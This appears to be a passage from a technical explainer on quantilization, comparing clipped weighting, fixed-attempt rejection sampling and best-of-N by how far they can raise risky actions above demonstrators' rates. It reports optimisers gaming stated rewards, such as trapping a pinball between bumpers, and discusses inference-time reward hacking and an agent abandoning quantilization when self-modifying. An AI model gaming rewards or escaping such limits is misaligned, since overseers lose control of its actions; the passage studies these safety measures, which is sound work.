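
| Task | Demonstrations | Stated reward | What the optimiser did | Size of the top 1% |
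|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | 4 |

Carey played the Mountain Car games, and Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper games in about four hours. The pinball games came from a public dataset. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

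The quantilizers beat the optimisers on the real aim in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q brought no substantial gain in Hopper. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but this overstates its advantage over imitation.

The theory's guarantee applies to only one of the three tasks, pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper. One possible reason is that Hopper had more data. The top 1% is 38 attempts in Hopper but only about four games in pinball.

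These programs also had no guaranteed ratio limit. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and approximated their intended policy. In Hopper, each joint could move by −1, 0 or 1, and the program took the expected value of the predicted movement. If the demonstrators pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the program would keep it still, which the demonstrators never did.

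### Solving for the clip in each state

The second construction keeps the exponential weights but chooses a new clip threshold in every state, which the capped KL policy requires. It needs a *cloned model*, μ̂(a|s), a network that has learned to imitate the behaviour policy and can generate actions. In each state, the program

1. draws m actions from the cloned model,
2. scores them with the critic and computes their weights, w = exp(A/β),
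3. finds the threshold c at which the average of min(w/c, 1) over the m actions equals q.

The average is 1 when c is below all the weights, and it falls towards zero as c rises, so bisection finds the solution. Bisecting the logarithm of c is faster because the weights can span many orders of magnitude. The baseline has no effect because raising it divides all the weights and the solution for c by the same factor.

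With q = 0.1 and β = 1, solving for the threshold at the junction gives c = 12.8, and the target crosses the yard exactly 10% of the time. In the state where one rare action is 15 points better than the common one, with β = 0.05, the threshold is c = 0.55. It reduces the likelihood ratio there to 10, from 80 under AWR's fixed threshold of 20.

These figures assume that the developer knows μ exactly. An average over m sampled actions has a relative error of up to about 1/√(qm), which is roughly 30% for q = 0.1 and m = 100. If the sample of 100 contains three yard crossings, c is 16.2 and the yard's ratio is 12.3. Training a network on these weights adds fitting errors.

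The program can avoid both problems by choosing directly among the m actions, giving each one a probability of min(w/c, 1)/(qm). No draw then has more than a 1/(qm) chance of selection. An action a appears m · μ̂(a|s) times among the draws on average, so its total probability is at most

m · μ̂(a|s) · 1/(qm) = μ̂(a|s)/q.

This limit is exact for any number of draws and any critic.

### Sampling with a fixed number of attempts

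The third construction needs no bisection. The program runs the sampler whose acceptance rate is the effective q, drawing up to N actions from the cloned model. If it rejects all N, it draws once more and takes that action whatever its score.

To find the ratio limit, write g(a) for the acceptance probability min(w/c, 1) and q for its average under the cloned model. The program reaches attempt i + 1 with probability (1 − q)ⁱ, so the probability that it ends up taking action a is

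π(a|s) = μ̂(a|s) · [g(a) · (1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹) + (1 − q)ᴺ].

Since g(a) is at most 1, the ratio π/μ̂ is at most

1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ᴺ = (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ⁺¹)/q.

The sum on the left has N + 1 terms, each at most 1, so the ratio is at most N + 1. The numerator on the right is at most 1, so the ratio is also at most 1/q. The limit is the smaller of N + 1 and 1/q.

The critic affects q but not N. For a limit of 10, the firm sets N = 9 and can leave c at any value. If a broken critic accepts only an action with a probability of one in a million under the cloned model, the program takes that action at most ten times in a million and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the model. At the junction, with a working critic, β = 1 and c = 20, nine attempts give the yard a ratio of 7.4.

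The drawback is that the program often falls back on unfiltered behaviour, in this case 53% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) analyses a sampler of this kind and shows that it rejects every draw with probability at most e^(−qN). By that formula, keeping the fallback below 1% at the junction takes 68 attempts. N + 1 is then 69, and the effective limit is 1/q = 14.8, which again depends on the critic. A firm that wants a fixed limit and a rare fallback can first solve for c in each state and then use many attempts.

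Their sampler falls back on one of the rejected draws instead of a new one, which lowers the limit from N + 1 to N. They also prove that no rule for picking one of the draws can approximate a target distribution with substantially fewer draws than rejection sampling needs.

### Best-of-N sampling

The argument that gives best-of-N sampling a limit of N covers any rule for choosing among the draws. The program always takes one of at most N + 1 draws, so the same argument also gives its limit of N + 1. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-N sampling, in which the ratio approaches N for top-ranked responses that are individually rare.

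*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows that, for continuous scores, the rank u of the response selected by best-of-N has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the response's likelihood ratio. With N = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. Best-of-10 takes 65% of its responses from the top tenth, while a 0.1-quantilizer takes all of them from there.

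The table compares the methods at the junction, with exact values for μ and the advantages. All the ratios are at most 10.

| Method | Main road | Back street | Yard | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 75% | 24% | 1% | 10.0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 90% | 10% | 11.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 5.6% | 84.8% | 9.6% | 11.4 |
| Clip solved for q = 0.1, β = 1 | 39% | 51% | 10% | 11.0 |
| Nine attempts, c = 20, β = 1 | 57% | 35% | 7.4% | 10.6 |

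Best-of-N is almost as good as the quantilizer here and very easy to implement, but developers often choose N based on how much computing time they have. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that performance eventually falls as N grows if the reward model is imperfect. In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, even though the reward model's scores stayed high. The paper's rejection sampler, whose regularisation setting limits how far it can move from the base model, did not deteriorate as N grew.

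The number of draws can also be random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies *Best-of-Poisson*, which samples this number from a Poisson distribution. The method is a substitute for exponential weighting, whose target is hard to estimate, and the loss from substituting it is negligible when measured by KL divergence. If the number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable with mean m, the ratio limit is m + 1, the average number of draws, although a single decision may use many more.

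Some developers train a network to reproduce the best-of-N distribution, so that one draw is enough. *BOND* does this for language models. The limit then holds only to the extent that the network matches that distribution.

Cetin and colleagues tried taking the best of 50 actions from a trained policy. On mixed data, with IQL and a large simple network, this raised a simulated four-legged robot's score from 94.0 to 97.1 but lowered a humanoid's from 92.1 to 80.9. Only the humanoid's logs lacked exploratory behaviour, which fits their view that the method needs varied data.

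### The limit is relative to the cloned model

Methods that sample from a cloned model limit π/μ̂, but the base rate ε measured from the logs is the rate under μ. If the cloned model is a single Gaussian trained on drivers who pass the bollard on either side, it hits the bollard 38% of the time, and a limit of 10 on the ratio to that model would allow the program to hit it every time. Even if a good clone departs from the couriers' behaviour in only one decision in 1,000, but each departure causes an accident, a program with a limit of 10 could have an accident in 1% of its decisions.

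The firm can therefore measure the clone's base rate by letting the clone act without selection, in a simulator or under supervision, and counting the accidents. If 300,000 independent decisions pass without an accident, ε for the clone is at most 1 in 100,000, and the limit applies directly to that figure. For harms that take years to appear or that the simulator leaves out, the firm can rely only on the couriers' history and its confidence that the clone resembles them.

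### What a developer can measure

For a policy that comes from weighted training, three measurements help:

- The *clipped share* is the proportion of sampled actions in a state whose weights reach c. If it is 5%, the target's ratio is at most about 20.
- The *average clipped weight divided by c* estimates the effective q, which gives the target's limit directly.
- *Estimated ratios*, π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s), on actions that the developer kept out of training show whether the network respects that limit.

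Averages over states can be misleading. Suppose the effective q is 0.5 in 99% of states and 0.001 in the other 1%. The ratio can reach 1,000 in the low-q states, but the average q of 0.495 would give a limit of about 2. The average of 1/q, about 12, is more informative. Total harm can grow by at most this factor if every state has the same base rate and the program visits states as often as the couriers did. If the harm is concentrated in the low-q states, it can still grow by a factor of 1,000. A developer should therefore check the lowest values of q and the states where they occur.

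Checking a sample of states cannot establish the maximum ratio across all states. If the limit is below 10 in every one of 300,000 randomly chosen states, the developer can be 95% confident only that it is 10 or higher in at most one state in 100,000.

Held-out demonstrations are also a poor place to look for high ratios, because the actions with the highest ratios are usually ones that demonstrators hardly ever take. If the program takes an action once in a hundred decisions and the couriers take it once in a billion, a million held-out records have only a 0.1% chance of containing it, while a sample of a thousand of the program's own actions will almost certainly include it.

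Testing the program's own actions supports a slightly weaker guarantee. If η is the probability that the program takes an action with a ratio above ρ, then

harm rate of the program ≤ ρε + η.

If the developer draws 300,000 independent actions from the program and none has a ratio above 9, then η is at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If ε is also at most 1 in 100,000, the program's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The smallest η that makes the inequality true for every possible harm is the *E_γ divergence*, with γ = ρ, which Block and Polyanskiy use in their proofs. The ratios still come from the cloned model, whose probabilities are least reliable for rare actions.

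### Will q keep shrinking?

Demski and Garrabrant object that quantilization gives its operator a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. At the junction, lowering a quantilizer's q from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average return from 11.5 to 13.5, but it also raises the accident rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Lowering q is tempting because, in a trial of 1,000 decisions, the firm would easily notice the better return but would have a 61% chance of seeing no accident.

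Deriving q from ε/δ is a partial answer, because lowering q then requires either more evidence that the demonstrators are safe or an explicit decision to accept more harm. If the number of attempts is fixed, the limit is also a single constant in the program, so an auditor can check it without understanding the critic.

Halving q can at most double a quantilizer's harm rate, provided that the ranking stays the same, which rules out some sudden failures. The harm rate is H/q, where H is the probability under μ of an action that is both in the top fraction q and harmful, and lowering q cannot increase H. If the firm sees no accident in 30,000 decisions at one setting, it can be confident that the rate at half that q is below 1 in 5,000. The doubling limit applies to each decision separately, so for a harm that takes ten decisions in a row, halving q can multiply the rate by 2^10, or 1,024.

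None of this removes the incentive to raise δ, because whoever is responsible for the program's performance may also be able to change it. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent. A program that only chooses routes can't do either, but one that writes and runs software might.

### How much can a few bits of selection achieve?

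Another objection is that a quantilizer is roughly an ordinary optimiser with a small output. Given a long list of random draws from the trusted distribution, an optimiser that can output only k bits can select any of the first 2ᵏ draws, and the best of those is typically in about the top 1/2ᵏ of the distribution. So a q-quantilizer does about as well as an optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. According to this objection, if restricting an AI system's output is not a satisfactory safety measure, quantilization isn't one either.

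The comparison is correct but incomplete. It gives the same ratio limit, since an optimiser that can choose among 2ᵏ draws can make any action at most 2ᵏ times as likely. The benefit and safety of that choice depend on the distribution of the draws. If a robot's motor commands are random, nearly all of them are useless, and finding a good sequence takes an extremely small q, at which the limit offers no protection. Skilled demonstrators have already done most of the selection, so at the junction 3.3 bits are enough to raise the average return from 10 to 11.5.

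With q = 0.01, an action that the couriers take once in a billion decisions still has a probability of at most one in ten million, however good it is. A very accurate clone can restrict the choice even more. If the state includes so much detail that the clone assigns 99.9% probability to one route, a 0.1-quantilizer can choose something else at most 1% of the time. The developer can give the clone less information to spread its probability more widely, but some of the alternatives will then be routes that a courier who knew the details would have avoided.
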